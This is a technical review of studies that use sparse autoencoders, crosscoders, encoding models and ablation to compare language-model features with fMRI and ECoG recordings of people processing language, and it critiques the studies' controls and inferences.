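In the earlier example of five features whose directions form a pentagon, call the directions d₁ to d₅ and the model's two numbers x. Suppose the best weights for a voxel point along d₁, so that the voxel seems to respond to feature 1. The two neighbouring directions, d₂ and d₅, add up to 0.618 times d₁. Therefore

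d₁·x = 1.618 (d₂·x + d₅·x)

for every sentence, and the same weights could mean that the voxel responds to features 2 and 5 and ignores feature 1. If we had a separate value for each feature, recordings could settle the matter. For a sentence in which only feature 1 is active, one description predicts a response and the other predicts none.

We can recover five values from two numbers only if few features are active at once. If just one is active, x lies along its direction. But if features 2 and 5 are both active at strength 1, x is exactly what it would be if feature 1 were active at 0.618. Sparse coding, the family of methods to which SAEs belong, assumes that such cases are rare. *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) writes it as a search for directions D and non-negative feature values z that minimise

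‖x − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

summed over all the activation vectors x. The first term is the error in reproducing the activations. The second adds up the feature values, so it favours explanations with few active features. In the ambiguous case it would choose feature 1, at a cost of 0.618λ, over features 2 and 5, at a cost of 2λ, even if features 2 and 5 were really the active ones.

According to *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025), the method recovers the features' true values with high probability if the features are sparse enough and the directions are right. Only the features' order and scale remain undetermined, so rotation is no longer a problem. In practice, though, the search can reach many different solutions.

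Zeng and Gallant applied this approach to word embeddings. They converted each word's vector into a longer list of non-negative "concept atoms" and used the list to predict fMRI recordings of people listening to stories. The atoms predicted brain activity as well as the original vectors did, and they separated overlapping brain maps for time, space and number. However, these atoms describe individual words, so we can learn little from them about features that a language model computes from context.

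Sparse features remove one ambiguity but can introduce another. In Lepori and colleagues' study, nearly 11,000 entries of the larger SAE were active on at least one of the 200 sentences. With so many more features than sentences, a huge number of combinations fit a voxel's responses equally well. Researchers therefore also assume that each voxel depends on only a few features. LASSO regression builds in this assumption by minimising

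‖y − Xw‖² + α(|w₁| + |w₂| + …)

which sets most of the weights to exactly zero.

Unlike the ridge penalty, the LASSO penalty changes under rotation, so it can distinguish models P and Q from the earlier example, but it may favour the wrong one. The voxel in that example responds to a + b. Predicting its response requires two weights of 1 with P's features, which add up to 2, but only one weight of 1.41 with Q's. LASSO therefore favours Q, even if the voxel's neurons keep a and b separate, as P does.

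*A Case for Sparse Positive Alignment of Neural Systems* reports a related problem in vision. In a case study of brain areas that prefer faces or scenes, ordinary regressions with positive and negative weights did not distinguish model features that matched those areas' preferences from features that didn't. The paper argues for more constrained mappings.

### Predicting a voxel from about 18 features

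Lepori and colleagues compared two kinds of SAE for Gemma-2-2B, a standard JumpReLU SAE and a larger Matryoshka SAE. The Matryoshka SAE's roughly 32,000 entries form five nested sets. The first 128 entries have to approximate the activations on their own, and each later set reduces the remaining error. Early entries therefore tend to capture general properties of a text, and later ones finer details.

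They also included the average surprisal of each sentence as a predictor, although it isn't an internal feature. For each voxel, they kept the 8,000 SAE entries that individually best predicted its responses, used LASSO to select a few of these, and fitted a ridge regression on the selected entries plus surprisal. They repeated all the steps within each training set, so the test sentences weren't used in the selection. The sentences were unrelated and in scrambled order, so the leak that Hadidi and colleagues found with shuffled splits is unlikely here.

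LASSO selected an average of 18 Matryoshka entries per voxel, and these predicted brain activity about as well as the raw activations did. The JumpReLU entries did somewhat worse. The Matryoshka entries also outperformed Zeng and Gallant's concept atoms on the same recordings.

LASSO selected about 18 of Gemma's SAE features per voxel, and a comparable number of neurons when Lepori and colleagues applied it to the raw activations. If each voxel responded to a few SAE features, and each neuron mixed many features, we would expect a good prediction to need more neurons than SAE features. The number 18 may therefore depend more on the amount of data and the LASSO penalty than on how many features each voxel responds to. The SAE made the predictors easier to name, but it didn't make the predictions more accurate or compact. In vision, *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals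 hidden alignment* found that using an SAE usually did improve predictions.

### Which features predict which voxels

Tuckute and colleagues had found two main patterns in these recordings, one that tracks how hard a sentence is to process and another that tracks whether its meaning is concrete or abstract. Lepori and colleagues used these patterns to pick groups of voxels whose responses were already partly understood.

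In voxels that respond more to difficult sentences, surprisal alone predicted responses as well as surprisal combined with SAE entries or raw activations. Surprisal is computed from the model's output probabilities, so the match in these voxels is not evidence about any particular internal feature. The same was true in the middle frontal gyrus, one frontal part of the language network, but SAE entries clearly improved predictions in the temporal parts.

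SAE entries also helped with voxels that prefer abstract or concrete sentences. Of the 160 voxels that prefer abstract sentences, 156 had a negative weight on an entry for scenery and 144 had a positive weight on an entry for emotions. These entries fit what Tuckute and colleagues concluded from human ratings, although nobody had trained the SAE to find these topics. But a negative weight on scenery doesn't show that scenery suppresses the voxel. Sentences about feelings are probably less likely to describe a place, so the regression can predict the same response from either the presence of emotion or the absence of scenery.

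Two other entries that often predicted activity in the language network, 44 and 71, show how easily a match can be misread. Both are active on the first token of a text. Lepori and colleagues averaged each entry over the sentence, so an entry with a value of 30 on the first token and 0 elsewhere would average 3 in a ten-token sentence and 2 in a fifteen-token one. The average therefore depends on the number of tokens. All the sentences have the same number of words, and Gemma splits rare words into more tokens, so the average also indicates whether a sentence contains rare words. The brain probably responds to the rare words, and the first-token entries match its activity only because the researchers averaged them over each sentence.

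### A cluster of voxels that respond to people

Some voxels respond reliably to the sentences but don't follow either of the two main patterns. Lepori and colleagues selected 160 of these and tested whether the entries that predicted one voxel also predicted the others, with weights of the same sign. SAE entries predicted most of these voxels poorly, but 32 voxels formed a cluster with shared predictors. The ten most typical predictors included entries for public figures, possessive pronouns, and emotions and relationships, so the researchers concluded that the cluster responds to people.

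They then used the same ten entries to predict 1,490 other voxels of this type from anywhere in the left hemisphere, and 275 were predicted well. In five of the eight participants, the regression gave at least seven of the ten entries the same sign as before for more than three voxels. Of the 178 such voxels in those five people, 80% were in the left temporoparietal junction, an area associated with reasoning about other people's thoughts. Only 23% of the voxels that the entries predicted well but with different signs were in that area. The researchers hadn't chosen the voxels by location, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

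This is evidence that Gemma's activations contain information about people that varies with activity in a plausible part of the brain, but not that Gemma has the brain's feature for people. The prediction combines ten entries, and the recordings can't show whether the brain divides this information the same way.

To test whether predictors transfer between voxels, Lepori and colleagues selected each voxel's entries using all 200 sentences, then tested them on other voxels' responses to the same sentences. Voxels in the same person can share noise, which could inflate the result. Transfer between people is more convincing because their noise is independent. In the language network, the average normalised score was 0.61 within a person and 0.49 between people, so most of the transfer doesn't depend on shared noise.

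### What the first 128 features show

The first 128 entries of the Matryoshka SAE (0.4% of the total) predicted the language network's responses better than all the other entries together. Lepori and colleagues infer that the features that organise language in Gemma partly overlap with those that do so in the brain. They found a similar advantage for early entries in recordings of people listening to stories, where they held out whole stories and excluded the first 100 seconds of each from scoring.

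The comparison is less one-sided than it looks, because it is harder to select the right entries from a larger pool. If all the entries were independent and unrelated to a voxel, the best of the 122 active entries in the first set would still correlate with the voxel at about 0.2 by chance, given 160 training sentences. The best of the nearly 11,000 in the other sets would reach about 0.3. LASSO therefore has more opportunities to pick a useless entry from the larger pool. Lepori and colleagues also tested each set separately and found the same preference for general entries. The selection problem can't fully explain that result, since the second set has only 342 active entries.

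A more serious problem, which they raise themselves, is that general features may do well only because voxels are such a coarse measurement. Suppose a voxel holds 100 groups of neurons, each responding to one general feature that all the groups share and one specific feature of its own. If all these features are independent and vary equally, the general feature accounts for half the variance in each group's activity. After averaging across the groups, the specific features together contribute only a hundredth as much variance as the general one, so about 99% of the variance in the voxel's activity comes from the general feature. The first 128 entries would then predict the voxel best even though specific features account for as much of the neurons' activity as the general one.

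Lepori and colleagues reply that a coarse set of features could also have failed to predict brain activity. This is a fair point, and it supports the limited conclusion that some of the broad distinctions that account for much of the variation in Gemma's activations also account for variation in brain activity. But we would expect this if, as Lampinen and colleagues suggest, both systems mainly reflect the most obvious differences between sentences. To infer that the model and the brain share features, we would need recordings detailed enough that specific features could have predicted brain activity better than broad ones.

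### Semantic features and a map of the cortex

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography*, asked which kinds of features predict brain responses. They trained sparse autoencoders on every fourth layer of GPT-2 XL and Llama-3.1-8B, then used the learned features to predict fMRI recordings of eight people who each listened to about six hours of stories. They held out whole stories for testing.

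GPT-4 labelled each entry as semantic, syntactic, lexical, related to prediction, or other, based on the 20 tokens that activated it most. For example, entries that respond to mental states count as semantic, and those that respond to word endings count as lexical. Two graduate students checked 500 entries per layer. Their labels agreed with GPT-4's at 0.81, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

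In layer 24 of GPT-2 XL, the semantic entries alone reached 94% of the score of all the entries together. Guo and colleagues' other comparisons put this figure in context:

| Entries used | Average correlation with brain activity | Share of the full score |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.304 | 100% |
| Semantic | 0.285 | 94% |
| Random, with the same total variance as the semantic entries | 0.213 | 70% |
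| Random, the same number as the semantic entries | 0.198 | 65% |
| All except semantic | 0.189 | 62% |

Semantic and non-semantic entries carry much of the same information. The non-semantic entries still reach 62%, so the semantic entries' 94% doesn't mean that the others contribute only 6%. In a variance partitioning analysis, 52% of the variance that the full set explained was unique to the semantic entries, and 28% was shared between categories.

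Guo and colleagues use the labels to explain why middle layers predict the brain best. In GPT-2 XL, the share of semantic entries rises from 12% in layer 4 to 41% in layer 24, where the brain score peaks, and falls to 22% in layer 44. Entries related to prediction become more common towards the output. These results add detail to Cheng and Antonello's two-phase account by suggesting what the earlier layers build. But the evidence, like much of Cheng and Antonello's, is only a correlation across layers.

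Their main test was whether each kind of content matched activity in the expected brain regions. They used three earlier research programmes on meaning in the brain to predict which of five regions should respond to each of five kinds of content: concrete things, events, emotions, social content and places. They marked 10 of the 25 combinations as likely matches before looking at the SAE results. Seven combinations were significant and six of these were among the ten, which would happen by chance only 0.7% of the time if the combinations were independent. (The paper's own list of significant combinations has eight, all of them predicted.) Half of the predicted combinations involve the two regions that semantic entries predict best overall, so part of the agreement may be due to those regions being easier to predict.

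Ratings of individual words produced a much poorer map, with only two significant combinations. However, the ratings covered only concreteness, two aspects of emotion, and social content. They didn't cover places or events, so they could hardly have reproduced the whole map. SAE entries may well do better because they reflect context, but this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of context.

The map shows that groups of GPT-2 XL's features carry information that different brain regions respond to. Because each group contains many features, the map does not match individual model features with individual brain features. A model could divide places into features quite different from the brain's and still produce the same map, as long as those features were active in passages about places.

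Guo and colleagues also report an activation patching test. Activation patching usually means changing a model's activations and observing its output, but they replaced the values of one kind of entry with their averages and measured how much the prediction of brain activity changed. They describe the result as consistent with a causal role for semantic features. That role is in the encoding model, and the test doesn't show whether GPT-2 XL needs the features to predict the next word.

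The size of the effect is also hard to interpret, because the reported drop in r² (0.14) is larger than the share of variance that the full set of entries explained (0.092). Fitting a new regression without the semantic entries gave a clearer result, with the correlation falling from 0.304 to 0.194.

### Features that differ between regions and moments

fMRI is too slow to show which features predict activity just before a word and which predict it just after. Kleinman and Goldstein (2026), in *Back to the Feature*, used ECoG recordings of people listening to a story to make this distinction. With raw activations, much the same dimensions seemed to matter in every region and at every moment. They attribute this to the fact that each dimension mixes several features, so different regions can draw on the same dimension for different reasons.

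With SAE entries and LASSO instead, the entries that predicted activity in the superior temporal gyrus differed from those that predicted it in the inferior frontal gyrus. The entries that predicted activity before a word began also differed from those that predicted it afterwards. A single brain score would not have shown either difference.

Lepori and colleagues found much less separation between regions. Entries selected for one language region predicted voxels in other language regions almost as well as voxels in the same region, with an average score of 0.50 compared with 0.51. The two results may be compatible, because the superior temporal gyrus includes areas that respond to the sound of speech, and fMRI may blur differences that last a fraction of a second. Entries selected for one region can also predict another because they correlate with the entries that matter there, so the lists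 selected for two regions may differ even when the information behind them is similar.

### Sorting features into shared and specific

A crosscoder is an SAE that learns one list of features for two systems at once. In principle, it can identify features that only the language model has, which an encoding model can't. Researchers developed crosscoders to compare language models with each other, and *クロスコーダーを用いた脳と言語モデルにおける内部表現の特徴量比較* (Aoki, Hamada and colleagues, 2026, in Japanese) adapted the method to compare a language model with a brain.

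They used fMRI recordings of one person listening to stories and activations from layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At each moment, the crosscoder combines the brain scan with the model's activations from two to eight seconds earlier and computes values for 1,024 features. It keeps the 64 highest and uses them to reconstruct both the scan and the activations. Each feature i has one direction in the space of voxels, bᵢ, and one in the model's activation space, mᵢ. The score

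rᵢ = (‖bᵢ‖ − ‖mᵢ‖) / max(‖bᵢ‖, ‖mᵢ‖)

is near 1 if the feature contributes almost only to the brain's reconstruction, near −1 if it contributes almost only to the model's, and near 0 if it contributes equally to both. Aoki and colleagues classed features between −0.2 and 0.2 as shared, those above 0.5 as mainly the brain's and those below −0.5 as mainly the model's.

They found that 24% of the features were shared. Only 4% were shared when they trained another crosscoder on scans in random order, so that the scans no longer matched the text. One shared feature was active for descriptions of places, and its largest brain weights were in areas known to process scenes. A feature for negative emotions belonged mainly to the brain, and one for colloquial speech belonged mainly to the model.

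The shuffled control shows that most of the shared features depend on the text, but not that the model and the brain represent the same thing. Suppose the brain has a feature for people and the model has one for pronouns. The two are often active together, and the crosscoder can use only 64 features at a time, so it saves space by representing both with one feature, which would count as shared. That feature would also disappear when the scans were shuffled, so the control can't detect the problem. For the same reason, the control can't detect a feature that tracks word rate.

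The crosscoder also has only 1,024 features. Llama-3.1-8B represents each token with 4,096 numbers at each layer, and Guo and colleagues' SAEs for the same model had 32,768 features. If Llama stores more features than it has dimensions, many of the crosscoder's features must be blends of several Llama features.

Labels such as "mainly the brain's" need similar caution. Some features with this label had striped patterns across the cortex, which Aoki and colleagues attribute to the scanner, and others were hard to interpret. The crosscoder reconstructed brain activity with an average correlation of 0.44, compared with about 0.1 for ordinary encoding models. Aoki and colleagues take this as a sign that the brain has features that Llama's activations don't explain. But the crosscoder receives the scan it reconstructs, so it can also reproduce noise that no model of language could predict.

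*Crosscoders Identify Shared or Specific Features*, an abstract for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, also reports colloquial expressions mainly in the model. However, its examples from the brain are language about the body, family and action instead of negative emotions. The finding about colloquial speech may therefore be more robust, although it could partly reflect the slowness of fMRI, which can hardly register a brief hesitation.

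Crosscoders can produce similar errors when comparing two language models, even without noisy recordings. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) found that the usual sparsity penalty can make a feature look specific to one model when it isn't. Aoki and colleagues avoid that penalty by fixing the number of active features. They acknowledge that correlations can't show whether the brain and the model compute the same thing, and call for interventions.

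### How far the matches depend on the dictionary and the labels

These studies can all find only the features that their SAE or crosscoder contains. The two SAEs for Gemma decompose the same activations, but one predicted brain activity better and with fewer entries per voxel. A researcher who had only the other SAE would have described the same voxels differently.

Guo and colleagues mention two known faults of SAEs, the splitting of a feature into several entries and feature absorption. In feature absorption, a general entry does not activate where a more specific entry has taken over its role. For example, an entry for people might be inactive in sentences about politicians because the entry for politicians already covers them.

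Both faults can hide a real match. Suppose a voxel and a model feature both respond to people, who appear in 100 of 200 sentences. If absorption keeps the SAE's entry from activating in 30 of those 100 sentences, the entry's correlation with the voxel falls from 1 to 0.73, although the model's feature still matches the voxel perfectly. Guo and colleagues obtained similar results with dictionaries of different sizes, which is more reassuring about broad categories, such as semantic features, than about individual entries.

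Features that are active in the same sentences are another problem, because LASSO may pick one of them almost arbitrarily. Lepori and colleagues checked for this by splitting the 200 sentences into two halves and repeating the selection on each. Of the 15 features that each half selected most often, 11 were the same. For individual voxels, however, only about a fifth to a quarter of the features selected in either half were selected in both. For example, if each half selected 18 features for a voxel, only six or seven would be the same. That is far more than chance would produce with so many candidates, but most of a voxel's list would still change with the sentences. Claims about a group of voxels are therefore much safer than claims about which features a single voxel has.

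Testing each feature separately avoids the arbitrary choice but also keeps features that only occur alongside the relevant one. *The Platonic brain bridge hypothesis* (2026) tests features this way in three multimodal models. It selects 184 to 190 SAE features per model by their correlations with seven brain networks, favouring features that correlate more strongly with one network than with the others.

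Labels add another source of error. They usually rest on an entry's highest values, while an encoding model also uses its weaker ones, which may occur in different passages. In Guo and colleagues' check, the students gave a different label to 18% of the entries GPT-4 called semantic, according to the detailed table, or 11% according to the text. Randomly changing a fifth of the labels didn't alter the ranking of the categories, so occasional mistakes can't explain the main result. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that a bias GPT-4 shares with GPT-2 XL could still affect it.

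An easily named predictor also doesn't have to be a feature of the model. *Evaluating scientific theories as predictive models in language neuroscience* describes an encoding model based on a language model's answers to 35 yes/no questions about each short stretch of a story. The answers predicted fMRI recordings 14% better than a much larger set of word-embedding features. Guo and colleagues found that a similar question-based method predicted brain activity about as well as their semantic SAE entries did. Very different sets of interpretable predictors can do about equally well, so good predictions don't show that a particular set contains the brain's features.

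### What the brain recordings add

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds a model's features without any brain data. For example, Gemma's feature for people was found before anyone compared it with a brain scan, and researchers can test what it responds to by giving the model more text. Brain recordings are therefore an expensive and noisy way to show that a feature is present.

Brain recordings are more useful for picking out features that correspond to distinctions people make. In Lepori and colleagues' study, the regressions for the language network selected 828 of the roughly 32,000 entries at least once, which leaves far fewer candidates to study. Recordings can also help check a label. If an entry that seems to stand for places predicts activity in areas that process scenes, the label becomes somewhat more credible. This check can fail, as it does with the entries for first tokens, which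 predict activity in the language network for a reason that has little to do with what they represent.

Researchers could in principle also use recordings to choose between two SAEs that reproduce a model's activations equally well, but they would be choosing the SAE whose entries are closer to the voxels' responses, which may not be the one whose entries are closer to the features that the model computes with. If voxels mix several features, the comparison could favour an SAE that mixes them too.

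A missing match is only weak evidence that an entry has no counterpart in the brain, because about two-thirds of the Matryoshka SAE's entries were inactive on all 200 sentences and so could not be tested for a match. An entry that is active only when a model recognises a test, or only in computer code, would almost certainly be among the inactive entries.

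## Whether the features that predict the brain are the ones the model uses

Researchers often test whether a language model holds information about a verb's tense by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts the tense from the model's activations. An encoding model works in much the same way, but predicts a voxel's response. Elazar and colleagues found that information a probe can easily read from BERT may matter little to BERT's output, and encoding models therefore share this limitation.

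Some algebra shows why. Suppose that, for a given token, an SAE entry has the value z and the direction d. Removing the entry subtracts zd from the activation vector. Let g be the gradient, which lists how fast the model's prediction error rises as each number in the vector increases. For small changes, removing the entry raises the error by about

−z (d · g)

How well the entry fits a voxel depends only on how z varies from sentence to sentence. Its effect on the output also depends on g, which reflects what later layers do with the vector and which the regression doesn't include. Two features that are always equally active fit every voxel equally well, but removing one may ruin the model's output while removing the other has no effect because its direction is perpendicular to g.

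### A matched ablation test

Researchers could still test whether a model is more likely to use features that predict brain activity. They would choose features that predict brain recordings after accounting for sentence length, position, word rate and surprisal. For each one, they would choose a control feature from the same layer that predicts the recordings poorly. Then they would remove each group in turn while the model reads new text, and compare how much worse the model gets at predicting the next word.

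The controls need to be active as often and as strongly as the features they are compared with. According to the formula, a feature that is twice as active does about twice the damage, other things being equal. Strong and frequent features are probably also easier to detect in fMRI, which averages over several words. Without this matching, the features chosen for their brain fit could do more damage just because they are more active.

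Ablation shows whether a model uses a feature, and comparison with control features shows whether the brain recordings helped to find it. If ablating the brain-predicting features and ablating the controls did equal damage, the model might use every feature in both groups, but choosing features by their brain fit would have been no better than choosing equally active features at random.

Which abilities get worse also matters. Suppose removing a feature that appears to represent people changed the model's choice between "who" and "which" but did not affect its arithmetic. That would be good evidence that the model uses the feature to represent people. If the model got worse at everything, the cause might be general disruption. If nothing got worse, the result would be harder to interpret, because several features may hold the same information and any one of them could be enough.

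A test of whether a model uses a feature has to measure the model's output, not how well the model predicts brain activity. Toneva's essay in The Transmitter, *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*, describes an experiment that measured brain prediction instead. Models trained only on text can predict activity in the auditory cortex, although they have never processed sound. Toneva's group suspected that this was because words with more letters usually have more sounds. When they removed information about word length from a model, it could no longer predict this activity. The result identifies the information behind the match, but it doesn't show whether the model needs word length to predict text. The patching test by Guo and colleagues has the same limitation.

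### Removing features chosen for their brain fit

*The Platonic brain bridge hypothesis* reports the nearest experiment so far, which tested three models that process video, sound and text together. The brain data came from four people watching the sitcom *Friends* in a scanner. For each of seven large brain networks, the researchers picked the 24 SAE features that correlated best with its activity, which gave 98 to 115 different features per model. They paired these with control features that had middling correlations and were active about as often and as strongly. They then set one group or the other to zero and gave the models multiple-choice questions from five benchmarks.

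In one model, Qwen3-Omni, removing the brain-selected features lowered accuracy on the benchmark OmniBench from 61.3% to 51.7%, while removing the controls lowered it by only about half a point. Over all five benchmarks, removing the brain-selected features lowered accuracy by 1.73 points more than removing the controls did. That is a net difference of about 67 questions out of 3,868, and 52 of those come from OmniBench. On the other four benchmarks together, the difference was less than half a point. In the other two models, the overall difference was close to zero.

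Even the result for Qwen3-Omni may not be due to brain fit. The researchers matched the control features to the brain-selected features on activity averaged over each scan, but they removed features token by token, and the control features were less active at the token level. Removing the brain-selected features therefore removed more of the activation vector, which could do more damage even if the model relied equally on both groups.

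The matching failed for two of the seven networks in all three models, with the brain-selected features 1.6 to 7 times as active as their controls. The researchers excluded these networks from their main measure of damage to brain prediction. But the accuracy test in Qwen3-Omni removed all 98 features, including those chosen for the two badly matched networks.

The comparison also used only one control group per model. If one or two of the 98 features are essential for answering OmniBench questions, they could account for the whole effect. Removing the features one at a time would test this. Repeating the comparison with many control groups would also show how often removing 98 equally active features lowers the score by nine points by chance.

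### Removing units that prefer sentences

In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) applied the localiser, which neuroscientists use to find a person's language network, to ten language models. They gave each model 240 sentences and 240 strings of made-up words, and picked the units whose response was most reliably stronger for the sentences. A unit here is one number in the output of one layer, so an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model has 131,072 of them.

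Removing a selected 0.125% of a model's units, about 160 in Llama 3, clearly lowered its scores on three language benchmarks, while removing the same number of random units had very little effect. A Mistral model with a selected 1% of its units removed continued "The quick brown fox" by repeating the word "fool". With a random 1% removed, it still produced "jumps over the lazy dog".

This is strong evidence that the models use the selected units. However, AlKhamissi and colleagues chose the units based on how the model responds to sentences, without brain recordings. The experiment therefore tests a selection method from neuroscience, not how well the units predict brain activity.

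The study compared how well the selected units and random units predict brain activity, using two sets of fMRI recordings. With very few units, the selected ones predicted better. But at the four sizes used for ablation, from 0.125% to 1% of units, the difference was significant in only two of eight comparisons. At 1%, the difference wasn't significant in either set of recordings, although removing the selected units severely impaired the models' language and removing random units hardly affected it.

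Two groups of units can therefore have similar brain scores but very different effects on the output. This is probably because most units mix many features. In Llama 3, a random 1% of units is about 1,300 numbers, enough for a regression to recover much of the information that predicts the brain. The other 99% contain the same information, so the model can work without these units.

The random units weren't matched to the selected ones for how strongly or how often they are active, so part of the difference could come from how much activity was removed. The damage was also broad. AlKhamissi and colleagues note that a model without the selected units can't understand its input, so it fails at any task given in words. But a person with damage to the brain's language network can often still do arithmetic and reason about other people's beliefs.

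The localiser method works much less well for other abilities. AlKhamissi and colleagues also looked for units specialised for reasoning about other people's beliefs and for demanding problems such as arithmetic, but found clear evidence of them in only a few models. A later, larger study, *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025), covered 11 language models and five models that also process images.

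Jamaa and colleagues removed the 1% of units that the localiser ranked highest and compared the effect with removing random units or the least active units. Removing the top-ranked units did not do significantly more damage on any benchmark. On a set of mathematics problems, removing the least active units did the most damage. Removing units chosen with arithmetic problems also impaired reasoning about beliefs more than removing units chosen with stories about beliefs.

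A unit that responds strongly during a task may therefore contribute little to it. The same may be true of units whose responses track activity in a brain region, because an encoding model also selects units by their responses rather than their effect on the task. However, the localiser for beliefs used only ten stories of each kind, and units that contribute more might have been found with a larger set.

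### Training a model to lose its match with the brain

Researchers can also train a model until its activations no longer predict brain activity, instead of removing particular features. Merlin and Toneva (2026), in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, did this with small versions of BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3.2. They attached a linear layer that learned to predict fMRI recordings from the model's activations, and trained the model to make that layer fail. At the same time, they kept training the model to predict words so that it wouldn't lose its ability to process text.

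The recordings came from eight people reading a chapter of *Harry Potter* and six people reading stories. For comparison, Merlin and Toneva trained other models in the same way on shuffled recordings, which no longer corresponded to the text. These "brain-preserving" models largely kept their match with the brain.

Merlin and Toneva then compared the two kinds of model on more than 200 language tasks, such as identifying parts of speech or deciding what a pronoun refers to. Over all models and recordings, the brain-preserving models did better significantly more often. The difference was clear for BERT and Llama. For GPT-2, it fell just short of significance with the *Harry Potter* recordings (p = 0.055) and was inconsistent with the other stories, where the training had removed less of the match with brain activity. Merlin and Toneva conclude that models need brain alignment to keep their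 linguistic competence.

The control isn't strict enough to support this conclusion. If the recordings match the text, the model can make the prediction layer fail by discarding whatever information predicts the recordings, which may include word meanings, topics, sentence length and much else. If the recordings are in random order, the model has hardly anything systematic to discard. So the two kinds of model probably differ in how much information they lost, as well as in whether that information predicts the brain.

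A better control would discard an equal amount of other information. For instance, researchers could build an artificial signal that is unrelated to the brain but that the model predicts as well as it predicts the recordings, then train the model to stop predicting it. If the brain-misaligned model still did worse than this control, brain fit would be a more plausible explanation.

Antonello and Huth's account of brain scores predicts the same result without giving the brain any special role. If a brain score mainly reflects how many generally useful features a model has, then training the model to lower its score will remove such features and make it worse at a broad set of language tasks. One of the tasks is on sentence length, which explains much of the brain score in some recordings.

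The tasks also don't measure which information the model uses. Merlin and Toneva scored the tasks with probes trained on each model's activations, so a lower score means a property has become harder to read from those activations. Their results are evidence about which information is present.

They measured each model's output by testing how well it predicted words in parts of the text it hadn't trained on. But they included a pair of models only if this measure did not differ significantly between the two. In the included pairs, the misaligned model therefore had no detectable disadvantage in predicting words, but it predicted brain activity much less well. Taken at face value, this suggests that the model didn't need the information it had lost to predict words.

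The original model may still have used this information, because the extra training may have taught it another way to predict the same words. Merlin and Toneva also measured the match only at the last layer, so earlier layers could still have computed and used the information. Ablating features in the original model, with no extra training, avoids the first problem.

### Training a model on brain recordings

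In brain-tuning, the opposite procedure, researchers train a model to predict brain recordings better. Merlin and Toneva cite earlier work by Moussa, Klakow and Toneva in which brain-tuning made a speech model better at tasks that involve meaning. In Merlin and Toneva's own study, brain-tuned models did better than the brain-preserving models on the language tasks for every combination of model and recordings.

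Part of this advantage may arise because training harmed the brain-preserving models. They were trained to fail at predicting randomly ordered recordings, while the brain-tuned models were trained to succeed at predicting recordings that matched the text. The two therefore differed in their training goal as well as their recordings. The brain-tuned models did better than the original models, which had neither kind of training, in most cases but not all. A fairer comparison would use models tuned to predict randomly ordered recordings.

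Toneva reports in The Transmitter that brain-tuned speech models better predict the brain activity of new people listening to new stories, and that the improvement goes beyond simple features such as word length. The models' layers also correspond more closely to the order in which the brain processes speech. The tuning seems to teach models something general about how people respond to speech, not just the quirks of particular recordings.

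But brain-tuning changes the model we want to understand. If a feature appears only after tuning, we learn little from it about the original model, except perhaps that the feature was missing or weak. If the tuned model also performs better, we don't know whether it uses the new feature, because training changes many features at once. To find out, researchers would have to remove that feature from the tuned model and see whether the improvement disappears.

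*The Platonic brain bridge hypothesis* also reports that training with brain data raised accuracy. The researchers added seven small modules to each model, one per brain network. They trained each module on questions about the *Friends* clips that most engaged its network, then adapted all seven to the five benchmarks. These modules gave higher accuracy than modules that started from random values in 14 of 15 combinations of model and benchmark, and the average advantage was 3.3 points.

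But the random modules had no training on the *Friends* questions, so the advantage could come from extra practice with questions about video and sound. The researchers acknowledge this and propose training the modules on the same questions, grouped in a way unrelated to the brain. The brain labels were also noisy. When the researchers labelled the clips separately using data from two pairs of viewers, the labels agreed for only 35% of clips, compared with 14% expected by chance. Such noisy labels are unlikely to explain most of the gain.

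### Choosing sentences that drive the brain

In *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models* (2024), Tuckute and colleagues used a language model to choose sentences that should produce especially strong or weak responses in people's language networks, then measured people's responses to them in a scanner. This is an experiment and not just a correlation, because the researchers changed what people read and measured the effect on their brain activity.

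The approach needs an encoding model that predicts the brain's response to any new sentence. According to AlKhamissi and colleagues, the data came from five people who each read 1,000 varied six-word sentences, and averaging over their language networks gave one number per sentence. Predicting extreme responses is a harder test than predicting ordinary held-out ones, because a regression that relies on accidental correlations in its training sentences is likely to fail on sentences chosen for their extreme predictions.

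But the researchers changed the brain's input and left the language model unchanged. Two language models could have identical activations up to the layer that the encoding model reads, while later layers use a certain feature in only one of them. The encoding model would make the same predictions from both, so researchers would choose the same sentences, observe the same brain responses, and be unable to tell from them which model uses the feature.

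Because the method predicts one number per sentence, it can't identify which features produce a response. A sentence that strongly activates the language network may differ from other sentences in many ways, and the encoding model may rely on any combination of those differences.

### What recordings add to direct inspection

Researchers can identify which parts of a model matter without any brain data. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, studied six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks. The tasks covered language, formal reasoning such as arithmetic and code, reasoning about the physical world, and reasoning about other people. Each task used pairs of slightly different inputs that require different answers. For example, "the key" should continue with "is" and "the keys" with "are".

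They used attribution patching to estimate how much each neuron contributes to a task. For each neuron, they multiplied the difference in its activation between the two inputs by the gradient of the model's preference for one answer over the other. The product approximates how much that preference would change if the neuron's value for one input replaced its value for the other. This method gives estimates for all neurons at once. They then made the replacement for the top 0.1% of neurons and measured the effect on all the tasks.

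Replacing the top neurons for one task lowered accuracy on other tasks of the same kind by 25.9% on average, but on tasks of different kinds by only 2.5%. Replacing the language neurons had the most specific effect, lowering accuracy on other language tasks by 20.4% and on everything else by less than 0.5%. Effects this specific are hard to attribute to general disruption. The localiser units, which AlKhamissi and colleagues chose by their responses rather than their effect on the output, had no effect as selective as these.

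Attribution patching weakens one of the main arguments for brain recordings, that they can narrow down which features to study. The method can estimate the effect of every neuron, and researchers can apply the same calculation to SAE features, so they have less need for a shortlist. Collecting brain recordings costs far more, and researchers would still need to ablate a shortlisted feature to show that the model uses it.

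Probes are also usually a better way to find out what information is present. To test whether a model represents tense, for example, a researcher can label thousands of sentences and use some of them to rule out confounds such as length.

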